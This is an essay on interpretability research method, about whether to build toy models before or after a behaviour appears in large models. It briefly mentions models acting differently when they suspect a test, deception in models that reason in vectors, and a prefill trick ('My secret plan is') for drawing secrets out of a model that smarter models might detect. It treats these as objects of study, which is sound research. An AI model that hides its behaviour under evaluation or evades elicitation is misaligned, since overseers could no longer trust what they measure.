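DeepMind leans toward building a toy model only after somebody has seen the phenomenon in a large model. Researchers had speculated for years about models that behave differently when they suspect a test, but the team says that hardly anyone saw this happen before 2025, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made it possible to study properly. The team also advises waiting to work on detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. This work may be extremely important, but nobody knows what those models will look like.

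Waiting until a behaviour is seen in a large model before building a toy of it helps researchers avoid studying something that large models don't do, but it has two drawbacks. A toy built to reproduce a known effect is only weak evidence about what causes that effect. And some behaviours may not be clearly seen in a large model until they cause the accident that the research was supposed to prevent.

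The other rule is to begin with the toy but write down what it predicts about a large model before looking at that model. Liu and colleagues' exponent for the effect of width is a good example of a prediction that could have failed. DeepMind is more lenient. It lets explorers choose a proxy task after they have their findings, so a useless finding can pass by luck. If such a finding has a 5% chance of seeming to help with any one task, a researcher who tries 20 unrelated tasks has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. DeepMind does ask for tests that are not trivial. In one of its examples, the features for whether a model recognises a person or thing also affected whether it refused to answer, although the search that found them had made no reference to refusals.

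An exchange in the comments on DeepMind's post shows where the second rule is most useful. One way to get secrets out of a model is to write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This works well now, but a commenter expected smarter models to notice the trick. The commenter suggested training a model organism to recognise it, then comparing the trick with methods that read the model's internals. The results might reverse the conclusion researchers would draw from today's models. The post's author was happy with an organism built for one narrow test, but doubted that anyone could learn something general just by playing with it. The commenter largely agreed.

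That exchange suggests choosing between the rules by how much harm waiting could do. Researchers lose little by waiting for a large model to show a harmless quirk, but if a behaviour would be dangerous the first time it appeared, they have to start with something artificial. Their main protection against being misled by it is a prediction fixed in advance. That prediction should also hold when they build the model organism differently, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly on the training method.

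Researchers can also use both rules on the same project. They can build a toy that reproduces something a large model does, then predict something about the large model that they have not yet checked. The group that built the toy for cross-layer transcoders did roughly this when it went on to look for crowded early layers in GPT-2 Small. That prediction could have failed, and checking it took one more experiment on a model that anyone can download.
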